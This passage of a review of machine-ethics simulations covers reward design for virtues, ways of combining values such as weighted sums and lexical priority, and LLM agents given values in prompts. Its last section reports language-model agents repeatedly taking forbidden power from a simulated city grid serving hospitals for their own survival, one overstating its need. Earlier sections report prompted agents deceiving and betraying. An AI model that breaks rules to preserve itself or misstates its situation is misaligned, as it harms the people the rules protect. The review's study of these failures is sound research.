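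Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi later studied larger populations with a mixture of moral types in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), and found that some types could steer selfish agents towards cooperation. In their 2025 conference paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, they used rewards of this kind to fine-tune a language model on a repeated game. Some of the moral strategies it learned carried over to other games.

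An agent that follows a single moral theory can also behave in extreme ways. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents that were uncertain which moral theory was right and found that this uncertainty could help curb extreme behaviour.

### Virtues that develop with experience

The virtue-based rewards above apply to single actions or their results. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) instead gives agents lasting character traits. Each of its 100 agents has separate levels of courage, generosity and honesty, ranging from −1 to 1. For courage, −1 is cowardice and 1 is recklessness, which follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two extremes.

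The agents live on an island and cross bridges every day to find food. They can tell the truth or lie about where the food is, and they can share food or refuse. An agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water on the way out and drowns unless another agent rescues it. The strength of the current is a random number between −1 and 1, and an agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than that number. A failed rescue kills both agents.

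After each response to another agent, the program checks whether the agent's "eudaimonic value" rose or fell. ("Eudaimonia" is Aristotle's word for flourishing.) If the value rose, the program strengthens the trait behind the action, and if it fell, the program weakens it. Stenseke tried three definitions of flourishing: self-interest, praise from others without blame, and a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents could also copy the traits of more successful agents with the same aims. The death rates below are the average number of deaths per day divided by five:

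| What the agents learn from | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.45 | |
| Self-interest | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mixture of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | **1.80** |

Even the best result therefore means about nine deaths a day among 100 agents, with new agents replacing the dead. Copying improved results slightly where the aims were good, but made them much worse in the selfish society.

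It is more surprising that praise and blame did only a little better than no learning at all. Stenseke's explanation is that praise encourages reckless self-sacrifice, and the rules for rescues show how. If the current is s, a rescue fails with probability (1 + s) / 2 and then costs two lives, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + s. Without a rescue, one agent dies. A rescue therefore saves lives on average only when s is below 0. If somebody is always nearby to help, the expected deaths per fall are:

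| Courage of the potential rescuer | Attempts a rescue | Expected deaths per fall |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Never | 1 |
| 0 | When the current is below 0 | **0.75** |
| 1 | Always | 1 |

Completely fearless rescuers are thus no better at preventing deaths than complete cowards. But other agents praise every rescue attempt, so the reward pushes courage past the point where it saves the most lives. The agents never saw the death rate, which Stenseke used only to measure outcomes. It revealed this flaw, which a count of praise would have hidden.

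Some of the other rules are less convincing. Stenseke says selfish agents are more likely to beg for food, but his published formula multiplies hunger by (generosity + 1) / 2, which makes generous agents beg more. Honesty also fits the scheme poorly, because it is hard to see why an agent should tell the truth only in moderation. Stenseke accepts that some values may be "simply good".

These agents develop their traits according to the results of their actions, but Stenseke argues that this does not make them consequentialists, because their character produces the action. An agent with courage at 0.5 attempts a rescue whenever the current is below 0.5, without first calculating what will follow. The approach is still debated, and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a critique and a roadmap for further work.

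Stenseke also warns that the death rate is a crude test, because it leaves out values such as equality, freedom and justice. In his simulation, each kind of situation involves only one virtue, so courage, generosity and honesty never conflict.

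## Combining several values

On Stenseke's island each situation calls for only one virtue, but a fishing policy affects several values at once. Suppose the village cares about the lowest catch, the fish left after ten seasons, and expected deaths:

| Measure | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest catch | 10 | **16** | 12 |
| Fish left | 50 | 70 | **100** |
| Expected deaths | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.15** |

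Open access is the worst policy on all three measures. Choosing between the other two takes a rule for combining the measures, and every such rule makes a moral claim:

| Rule | Moral claim | Choice in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Enough of one value makes up for a loss of any other | Depends on the weights |
| Product | Doubling one value makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero | Low equal quota |
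| Limit of 15 on the lowest catch | Nothing makes up for leaving anyone below the line | Family quotas |
| Lexical priority for life | No amount of fish justifies any increase in expected deaths | Low equal quota |
| Undominated set | One policy is clearly better than another only if it is worse on no measure | Family quotas or low equal quota |

### Weighted sums

Fish and deaths have different units, so modellers usually convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 before adding. A common method gives 0 to the worst option on the list and 1 to the best:

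Scaled score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

The lowest catch under the low equal quota, for example, scores (12 − 10) / (16 − 10), or 0.33. The last two rows below are weighted sums, with the weights in the order of the measures:

| | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest catch | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fish left | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
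| **Equal weights** | 0 | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| **Weights of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275** | 0 | **0.78** | 0.70 |

If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, family quotas rank first when the weight on the lowest catch exceeds 0.375. Choosing 0.45 instead of 0.33 therefore changes the result, but few modellers could give a moral reason for preferring one weight to the other.

Weighted sums are popular partly for convenience. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) explains that they let researchers use learning methods designed for a single reward. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew et al. (2024) warn that a single reward may be a poor fit when values or stakeholders conflict.

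Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose option A scores 1 and 0 on two values, option B scores 0 and 1, and option C scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, C always gets 0.4, and either A or B gets at least 0.5. Someone who cares about balance might still prefer C, and multiplying the two scores instead of adding them would select it.

### How an option that nobody wants can change the winner

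If the council rejects open access and the modeller deletes it from the list, the scaled scores of the remaining policies change, even though the policies themselves do not. Family quotas now score 1 for the lowest catch and 0 for the other two measures, and the low equal quota scores the reverse. With weights of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, family quotas won by 0.78 to 0.70 before the deletion, but the low equal quota now wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

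Decision analysts call this rank reversal. It happens because the options being compared determine the length of each scale. With open access included, expected deaths range from 0.15 to 0.40, so the difference of 0.05 between the other two policies covers a fifth of the scale. Without open access, the same difference covers the whole scale and counts five times as much. The difference in the lowest catch grows only from two thirds of its scale to the whole scale.

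The implied exchange rate between deaths and fish therefore changes too. One expected death counts as much as about 15 fish for the worst-off villager when the list has three policies, and about 49 when it has two. Rank reversal also makes the method easy to manipulate, since a supporter of family quotas could get them ranked first by adding a terrible policy to the list.

Fixed reference points prevent this. The modeller decides in advance what counts as 0 and 1 on each scale, whatever the options are. For example, the lowest catch could score 0 at 0 fish and 1 at 15 or more, since a villager needs 15 over ten seasons. The stock scale could run from 0 to 100, and the scale for expected deaths from 4, when everyone drowns, to 0. With the same weights as before, family quotas score 0.904 and the low equal quota 0.900, whether or not open access is one of the options.

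The reference points are still a moral choice. If the score reaches 0 at 1 expected death instead of at 4, the low equal quota wins by 0.869 to 0.863. Exchange rates make this choice easier to judge. On the scale that ends at 4, preventing one death counts the same as giving the worst-off villager only 2.3 extra fish. Hardly anyone would accept that rate if they saw it written down, so it is better to choose the exchange rates first and calculate the weights from them.

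### Products

Multiplication avoids some of these problems, because a change of unit multiplies every option's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The modeller can therefore multiply the lowest catch, the fish left and the expected number of survivors without scaling them:

| What counts as catch | Open access | Family quotas | Low equal quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fish | 1,800 | 4,256 | **4,620** |
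| Only fish above the first 10 | 0 | **1,596** | 770 |

The second row would make sense if a villager needed 10 fish to stay alive. As with the Nash product, the result depends on where zero is set.

The result also depends on whether the modeller counts deaths or survivors. Moving from family quotas to the low equal quota cuts expected deaths by a quarter but raises the expected number of survivors by only 1.3%, from 3.80 to 3.85. A product that uses survivors therefore gives very little weight to the danger.

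Multiplying scores works especially badly when the scale gives 0 to the worst option on the list. If open access is removed from the list, each remaining policy is the worst on at least one measure, so both products are 0.

### Limits and lexical priority

Requiring the lowest catch to be at least 15, the amount each villager needs, rules out every policy except family quotas. This method needs no weights, and adding or removing other policies doesn't affect whether a policy passes. But a minimum treats a catch of 14.9 the same as a catch of 2, and several minimums together may rule out every policy. If the village also requires at least 80 fish in the sea, all three policies fail, and someone has to decide which minimum to relax.

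Lexical priority ranks the values and uses a lower-ranked value only to choose between options that tie on the higher ones. With life ranked first, the low equal quota wins because it has the fewest expected deaths, 0.15. The lower-ranked values rarely matter, because exact ties are rare. Even two equally dangerous policies would seldom produce the same number of deaths over 1,000 runs, so the choice between them could come down to chance.

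Tiny risks are a harder problem for strict priority. Suppose a new policy gives every villager 16 fish, keeps the stock full and leads to 0.1501 expected deaths. Everyone gets a third more food than under the low equal quota, but one more villager dies per 10,000 runs on average. Under strict priority for life, the new policy ranks below the quota, and it still would if the gain in food were a thousand times larger. Yet people accept such risks all the time, for instance when they cross a road to buy lunch.

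Defenders of priority can reply that risks below some threshold should count as zero. If the village accepts up to 0.20 expected deaths, family quotas and the low equal quota tie on life, and family quotas win if the lowest catch is compared next. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for self-driving cars uses a similar threshold.

A threshold also creates problems, because small risks add up. If the village ignores any risk below 0.001 per trip, a fisher could make 500 trips at a risk of 0.0009 each and face a 36% chance of drowning. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a similar objection in 2006 to theories with absolute prohibitions, arguing that two acts may each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. A modeller can reduce the problem by applying the threshold to a whole run instead of to each step.

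The threshold should also apply to the level of risk and not to the difference between options. Suppose the village treats differences of less than 0.04 expected deaths as ties, and lets the lowest catch decide between tied policies:

| Policy | Expected deaths | Lowest catch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 |
| B | 0.13 | 12 |
| C | 0.16 | 14 |

Policy B beats policy A on catch, and policy C beats B on catch, but A beats C on the protection of life, so none of the three is best. This cycle cannot occur if all policies below a fixed level count as tied.

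It seems right to measure the priority of life against a level of risk people would accept, but doing so means giving up the claim that this priority is absolute. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much danger a better catch can justify.

### Leaving the choice to people

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Family quotas and the low equal quota both dominate open access, so the modeller can discard open access and let the villagers choose between the other two. This approach suits people who think some values are incommensurable.

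*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* similarly recommends giving a learning agent a separate reward for each goal and considering the whole Pareto set (the undominated options), so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit.

The set of undominated policies tends to grow as the modeller adds measures. If the village also cares about the total catch, open access joins the set because its total of 100 is the highest. A council can discuss three policies but probably not three hundred, and a learning agent that acts thousands of times per run can't consult the council before every step.

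### The smallest ethical weight

A weighted sum can reproduce lexical priority if one weight is large enough. Suppose the village scores each policy by its lowest catch minus *w* times its expected deaths. The low equal quota beats family quotas if 0.05 × *w* is more than 4, so any weight above 80 gives the same choice as strict priority for life.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, devised an algorithm that finds such a weight for a learning agent. The agent's reward at each step is:

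R = R<sub>0</sub> + w × (R<sub>N</sub> + R<sub>E</sub>)

R<sub>0</sub> rewards progress towards the agent's own goal, R<sub>N</sub> is a penalty for breaking norms, and R<sub>E</sub> is a reward for praiseworthy actions. An ethical strategy is one that achieves the best possible totals for both norms and praise, so an agent cannot make up for broken norms with good deeds. The algorithm has three steps:

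1. Find every strategy that would be best for some value of *w*.
2. Among these, pick the ethical strategy that does best for the agent's own goal.
3. Find the weight above which this strategy beats all the others, from every state.

The example is a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent loses 1 for each step before it reaches its destination and earns 20 there. Throwing the rubbish at another agent costs 10 in ethical reward, and putting it in a bin earns 10. The totals below are discounted:

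| Strategy | Own goal | Norms | Praise | Best if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
| Clear the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | Between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

The last two strategies tie when 0.59 + 2.4*w* equals 2.27, which gives *w* = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained an agent by Q-learning, and it learned to use the bin.

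The minimum weight of 0.7 depends on the scale of the ethical rewards and on the agent's patience, so by itself it is a poor measure of how much civility matters. If the ethical rewards were 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, the weight would have to exceed 7. The totals in the table correspond to a discount factor of 0.7, with each more considerate strategy taking one step longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the minimum weight would be only 0.3, because a patient agent loses less by arriving late.

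The starting point matters as well. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation in which an agent may have to rescue someone. A weight of 0.53 was enough when every run began in the same state, but ethical behaviour from every possible state required 3.56. A weight that works for ordinary runs may therefore fail in a rare situation where doing the right thing costs the agent more. (The paper gives 3.45 as the weight used in training, so either one of the figures is a misprint or the guarantee did not strictly apply.)

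The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **An ethical strategy exists.** One strategy has to be best for both norms and praise. If the village treated the lowest catch as praise and expected deaths as a norm, no policy would qualify.
- **The rewards are right.** The proof shows that the best strategy follows the ethical rewards, not that those rewards capture civility.
- **The agent finds its best strategy.** Q-learning can do this in a small grid, but an agent in a large simulation may settle for something worse.
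- **Other agents do not learn.** In the example, the other agent's behaviour is fixed. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez later extended the method to groups of learning agents.

The method also has the problem of tiny risks. The weight on deaths would have to exceed 40,000 for the low equal quota to beat the new policy with 0.1501 expected deaths and a lowest catch of 16. The algorithm would find this weight without checking whether the sacrifice was sensible.

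Researchers have since adapted the approach to more than one value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, tested a simulated self-driving car with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own goal). The behaviour the car learned depended on the order of the values. Neufeld et al. (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective and let an algorithm choose the weights, because choosing them by trial and error makes it hard to enforce a ranking of norms.

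### The AI Economist

The planner in *The AI Economist* multiplies two values. In the 2022 version, simulated workers with different levels of skill gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income. The planner taxes and redistributes that income over ten periods of 100 days each. Workers and planner both learn by trial and error, the workers to increase their own utility and the planner to increase:

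Score = equality × productivity

ZDNet's *Salesforce's AI Economist research wants to explore the equilibrium* defines equality as how similar people's incomes are and productivity as the sum of all incomes. The two conflict because higher taxes transfer more money to the poor but give workers less reason to work. If the planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity, it can't get a high score from a society in which everyone is equally idle.

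If equality is one minus the Gini index, this score is Sen's measure multiplied by the number of people. In the village, the score is 70 for open access, 72 for family quotas and 48 for the low equal quota. Drowning and the fish stock don't affect it.

The researchers compared the planner with a free market, taxes modelled on US rates, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The planner achieved a higher product than any of these with both 4 and 10 workers, and it also did better when they trained and evaluated it on a utilitarian measure. These differences were statistically significant, but the planner's lead over the Saez formula in social welfare was not statistically significant in a simpler, single-step economy.

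The project's entry with IRCAI (2021), an AI research centre, claims "16% higher equality and productivity" than under the Saez formula. This could mean that both values rose by 16%, which would raise their product by 35%. It could also mean that the product rose by 16%, which would happen if, for example, equality rose by 30% and productivity fell by 11%. Reporting the two values separately would let readers judge the trade-off.

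The entry also describes pandemic policies that, in simulation, reduced deaths "by 3x" compared with actual US policies in 2020, with similar unemployment. This result is easier to interpret than a combined score because readers can see the improvement without deciding how to weigh lives against jobs.

A more basic criticism is that the project claims to be neutral, although multiplying equality by productivity is a moral choice. Marginal Revolution's *A Real World AI Economist?* (2020) quotes Salesforce, the company behind the project, as saying that the framework can "objectively automate policy design and evaluation". If the modeller used the square root of equality instead, which gives it less weight, open access would beat family quotas in the village by 84 to 76. *The AI Economist* notes that the designer can choose any policy objective.

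The comparison also somewhat favours the planner, because it trained on the same score that the researchers used to judge it. US tax rates were not designed to maximise that score in a simulated world where the resources are wood and stone.

The simulated workers' ability to adapt is a strength. The economist Robert Lucas argued that people respond to new policies, so their behaviour under old policies is a poor guide to how they will behave under new ones. *The AI Economist* claims to avoid this problem. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), some simulated workers learned to avoid tax by lowering their productivity to reach a lower bracket and then raising it again, which a model with fixed behaviour would miss. But this does not show that real workers would respond in the same way or to the same degree.

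### Agents that consult several principles

A combined score can also guide each agent separately. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, built agents called PriENE that follow four principles. Egoism enters through the agent's ordinary reward. After each action, the agent also checks three things:

- **Utilitarianism:** did total well-being rise?
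- **Maximin:** did the lowest well-being rise?
- **Egalitarianism:** did the sum of everyone's distances from the average fall?

Each principle produces a positive response if matters improved, a negative one if they got worse, and zero otherwise. The agent adds the average of the three responses to its reward. RAWL·E agents, by contrast, check only the minimum.

Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two other ways to settle conflicts: making the overall response negative if any principle objects, or using the most common response. The choice matters. Suppose three agents have well-being of 2, 6 and 10, and an action changes this to 3, 6 and 7. The total falls, the minimum rises and inequality falls. If each response is 1 or −1, the three methods give:

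| Way of combining | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 |
| Negative if any principle objects | −1 |
| Most common response | 1 |

Averaging takes a weighted sum of the directions of change and ignores their sizes, so a large loss in total well-being counts no more than a tiny rise in the minimum. The choice of principles also affects the weighting. Maximin and egalitarianism often agree, so including both in effect gives concern for the badly off twice the weight of total well-being. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that different ways of combining principles may suit different situations, but leaves it to future work to determine which suits each situation.

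Woodgate and Ajmeri tested the agents in a world where each can pick berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. They ran 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps for each kind of society:

| Society | Gini index of berries | Fewest berries | Total berries | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | **79.51** | 106.20 |
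| Egalitarian | 0.38 | **3.23** | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | **0.37** | 2.81 | 78.64 | **106.85** |

The PriENE society beat each specialised society on its own measure, with more berries in total than the utilitarian society, a higher minimum than the maximin society and less inequality than the egalitarian society. Across the four measures, it dominates the egoist and utilitarian societies. It does not dominate the maximin society, which had more berries in total, or the egalitarian society, which had a higher minimum.

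Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary. They report no measure of variation between runs, so the lead over the egalitarian society on inequality, 0.37 against 0.38, could easily be chance. They also apply the principles to well-being but measure the results in berries, which may be why the maximin agents did not achieve the highest minimum.

Deaths complicate the comparison further. An episode ends early only when every agent has died, so average lengths of about 100 steps out of 200 mean that many societies died out. The agents also compute well-being only over living agents, which makes the maximin principle prone to survivorship bias.

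## Giving a value to language-model agents in words

For the agents in the last two sections, the modeller had to write a formula for every value, even if it was only a bonus for raising the minimum. For a language-model agent, the modeller can write the value as a sentence in the prompt, such as "You value fairness", and a large language model determines what a fair villager would do.

In each time step, the program builds a prompt from the rules of the simulation, the agent's situation, its recent memories and the sentence about the value. The language model replies with an action in a fixed format, such as "catch 2 fish", and the program carries it out. The agents can usually also send each other messages.

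### What the sentence leaves open

The language model supplies the conception of a value that the modeller names in the prompt. Suppose Y1 lives under family quotas and is prompted to value fairness. Y1 might protest that X1 and X2 catch 24 fish each while the Ys catch only 16, or accept the quotas because everyone catches at least the 15 fish they need. Both responses are fair-minded, and the prompt doesn't determine which one the modeller will get.

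The modeller therefore still needs outcome measures, such as the group gap, to find out how the agents acted on the word, even though no formula defines their motives.

Modellers have tried several forms of words. For a fisher in the village, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | What the language model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priority | "You value fairness more than a large catch." | What is fair, and how many fish it is worth |
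| Prohibition | "Never sail in a storm." | What counts as a storm, and whether to obey |
| Way of reasoning | "Ask what would happen if everyone caught this much." | The answer, and what to do about it |
| Internal variable | "You feel guilty about yesterday's catch." | How to make up for it |

The internal variable combines a number for guilt with a sentence. The program raises the number after certain actions and adds the sentence to the prompt whenever the number is high.

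### "What if everybody does that?"

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a way of reasoning in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends for good. Starting from a full lake, the five agents can each take 10 tons every month indefinitely. Two other versions use the same mathematics for a pasture and a polluted river.

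Survival time can be at most 12 months here, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Each language model played 15 runs, five of each version. These are some of the results:

| Language model | Survival rate | Survival time (months) | Equality (100 = all equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 94 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 91 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 94 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 90 |
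| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 91 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 91 |

Llama-3-70B used up the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 91 for equality, because its agents divided the last of the fish quite evenly.

In these runs, the prompts deliberately encouraged neither greed nor restraint. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, less would remain next month. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning universalisation and associate it with Kant. Survival time rose by 4 months on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. (The 24% gain in efficiency that they also report is the same result on another scale, since 29 is 24% of the 120 units an agent can take sustainably in a year.)

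However, the added sentence contained the sustainable amount, so it gave agents information as well as a moral test. The information probably helped, because language models choosing a harvest alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and those that were better at calculating the threshold also kept the resource going for longer. Further runs that gave agents the number without the moral test would show how much the moral reasoning added.

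Piatti and colleagues also gave one agent a selfish priority. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish cooperation before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and equality from 94 to 72. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer also knew nothing of the group's history, so its selfish instructions may not explain the whole decline.

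Newer language models have long since surpassed all of these, so the survival rates are out of date. The problem of mixing a moral prompt with useful information remains for any modeller who adds a helpful sentence and attributes the result to ethics.

### Ten values for a whole community

Schwartz's theory of basic values, which several of the earlier simulations borrow, gives modellers a ready-made list of priorities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, turned each of the ten into a prompt. The last column below is GPT-4o's score on a questionnaire for measuring these values, before it received any such prompt:

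| Value | Goal | Score (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 5.6 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 5.5 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 5.1 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 5.0 |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | 4.8 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 4.8 |
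| Hedonism | Pleasure | 4.5 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 4.3 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 3.7 |
| Power | Control over people and resources | 3.2 |

Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts to communities of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each resident consumes about one unit of resources a day and starts with about eight. Residents earn more by working in one of three factories, whose combined capacity of 25 units a day only just covers the community's consumption. They can also give resources away, merge factories, spend resources to create a new resident or attack someone. A successful attack removes the victim from the community and gives the attacker their resources.

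In the main experiment, all residents of a community had the same prompt, which told them either to embrace a value or to reject it. The clearest effects were:

| Prompt | Population | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Embrace benevolence | More stable | More cooperation, equality and communication, but output per resident fell from 1.3 to 1.2 |
| Reject benevolence | Quick collapse | More deception |
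| Reject security | Quick collapse | |
| Embrace power | Lastingly low | Cooperation fell from 0.9 to 0.7 and communication from 0.95 to 0.80, but output per resident rose |
| Embrace stimulation | Lastingly low | |
| Embrace tradition | Slightly less growth | Cooperation rose from 0.9 to 1.0 and equality from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Reject tradition | A brief boom, then levelling off | |

Conformity barely changed the population. The cooperation score is the share of cooperative acts among all acts of cooperation and betrayal, so its change under power means that betrayals rose from about 10% of these acts to about 30%.

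Rejecting power did not produce a healthy community either. Zhang and colleagues estimated the population at which a community tends to settle and the smaller one below which it tends to die out. A wider gap makes the community safer. The gap was 19.0 residents without a value prompt. It fell to 11.2 when half the residents rejected power and to 5.4 when half rejected benevolence, but rose to 21.4 when half rejected tradition. In the logs, residents who rejected power opposed hierarchy so firmly that they had little incentive to expand.

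Some of these effects depend heavily on the rules. An attacker loses nothing if an attack fails, and an attack on an agent with equal resources succeeds half the time, so the prompt is almost the only thing restraining an aggressive agent. Benevolence would probably matter less in a community with a police force. Zhang and colleagues describe the environment as a stress test.

The result for output is also less favourable to power than it looks. With *n* workers, a factory reaches this share of its capacity:

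1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.3(n − 6)</sup>)

The workers divide the output equally. A lone worker gets 18% of the factory's capacity, while each of eight workers gets 8%. Output per resident can therefore rise because other residents have died, and benevolence may have lowered it by keeping more residents alive. The equality score has a similar weakness, since it covers only survivors.

Zhang and colleagues ran each main condition only three times. They found broadly similar patterns with a language model from Mistral, and the effect of benevolence persisted with 100 residents, which makes the direction of the main effects more credible. The exact tipping points are less credible. The main text reports a sharp change from rejecting benevolence at about 25% of residents, and the appendix reports one for benevolence at about 50%.

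### Moral types as character profiles

A modeller who wants people with different morals in the same society can give each agent its own profile. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), Zhou, Tang and colleagues did this for a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. They wrote four moral types according to how far an agent's concern extends:

- **Self-focused** agents care only about themselves.
- **Kin-focused** agents also care about their relatives.
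- **Reciprocal** agents care about anyone who shows similar concern for others.
- **Universal** agents care about everyone.

Each run starts with two agents of each type. They gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' type. A type survives if it has any living members at step 80:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Self-focused |
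|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues point out that individual agents are just following instructions. A kin-focused agent that feeds its child is doing what its profile describes. They treat only what happens to each type of agent as a finding, which is the right distinction for any simulation of this kind.

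Even that finding depends on how Zhou and colleagues wrote the profiles. A purely selfish agent would have no interest in children, and one that cared for its children would count as kin-focused, so they defined the selfish agent as one that has children and then ignores them. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, so this definition puts selfish agents' children at a disadvantage from birth. That weakens the conclusion that evolution in the model strongly disfavours selfishness.

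The small number of runs also matters. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents do best when agents find it hard to judge each other, because nobody mistakes universal agents for enemies. The results from the setting with hidden types support this. Zhou and colleagues also cite the setting with less time to communicate, but in that setting reciprocal agents survived in three runs and universal agents in two.

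### How often agents break a prohibition

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests whether agents obey a moral prohibition when breaking it would benefit them. Four agents try to stay alive for 13 turns, and each loses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or transfer power to one another. They can also take 10 units at a time from a city grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt describes taking power from the grid as forbidden, harmful to humans and "a major ethical violation".

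When power is scarce, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 2.5 more, and the battery holds exactly enough for all four. When power is abundant, each starts with 30 and needs nothing. Mohammadi and Yavari ran 11 language models 10 times in each condition. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agents used the grid, out of at most 52 turns:

| Language model | Abundant power | Scarce power | Agents alive at the end, scarce power |
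|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |

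Agents given the same prohibition therefore ranged from almost perfect obedience to constant violation. The worst offenders violated it more under scarcity, but the need to survive explains little of their behaviour. Under scarcity, all four agents could have survived without the battery by using the grid once each. Under abundance, none of them needed the grid. In one log, a Gemini agent with 16 units on turn 5 described its power as "dangerously low", although it needed at most 9 from then on.

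The agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B obeyed the prohibition but did not manage to share. More than half of them died under scarcity, although 2.5 units each from the battery would have saved them all. Counting only violations would rank these two models best, even though they had the fewest survivors.

### Guilt as a number and a sentence

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave agents two internal variables, guilt and satisfaction. Guilt rises by 10 when an agent uses the grid. Satisfaction rises by 8 when an agent gives or receives power and by 5 for each turn the agent spends in the room where agents meet. Both fall by 1 per turn and cannot exceed 10. When either is high enough, the program adds text to the agent's prompt, such as "I feel a strong sense of guilt" followed by an urge to correct the mistake.

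They tested this on two of the worst offenders and compared it with a simpler method, in which the prompt described guilt and satisfaction from the start and the program tracked nothing. The figures are again uses of the grid per run:

| Version | Gemini 2.0 Flash, abundant | Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | Qwen 2.5 72B, abundant | Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt or satisfaction | 24.7 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 31.3 |
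| Described in the prompt only | **2.7** | 8.5 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Satisfaction variable only | 21.7 | 33.1 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Guilt variable only | 6.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Both variables | 4.8 | 8.2 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Both variables and a memory of past guilt | 3.9 | **5.7** | **0.9** | **3.9** |

Guilt produced most of the effect, and satisfaction alone barely affected Gemini. In five of the six comparisons, which include a middle level of power, the plain prompt did about as well as the two variables or better. The exception is Qwen under scarcity (6.9 against 20.8), which Mohammadi and Yavari use to illustrate their conclusion that the variables are far more effective than the plain prompt. The variables have a clearer advantage once agents also remember their guilt, but memory adds still more text about guilt to the prompt.

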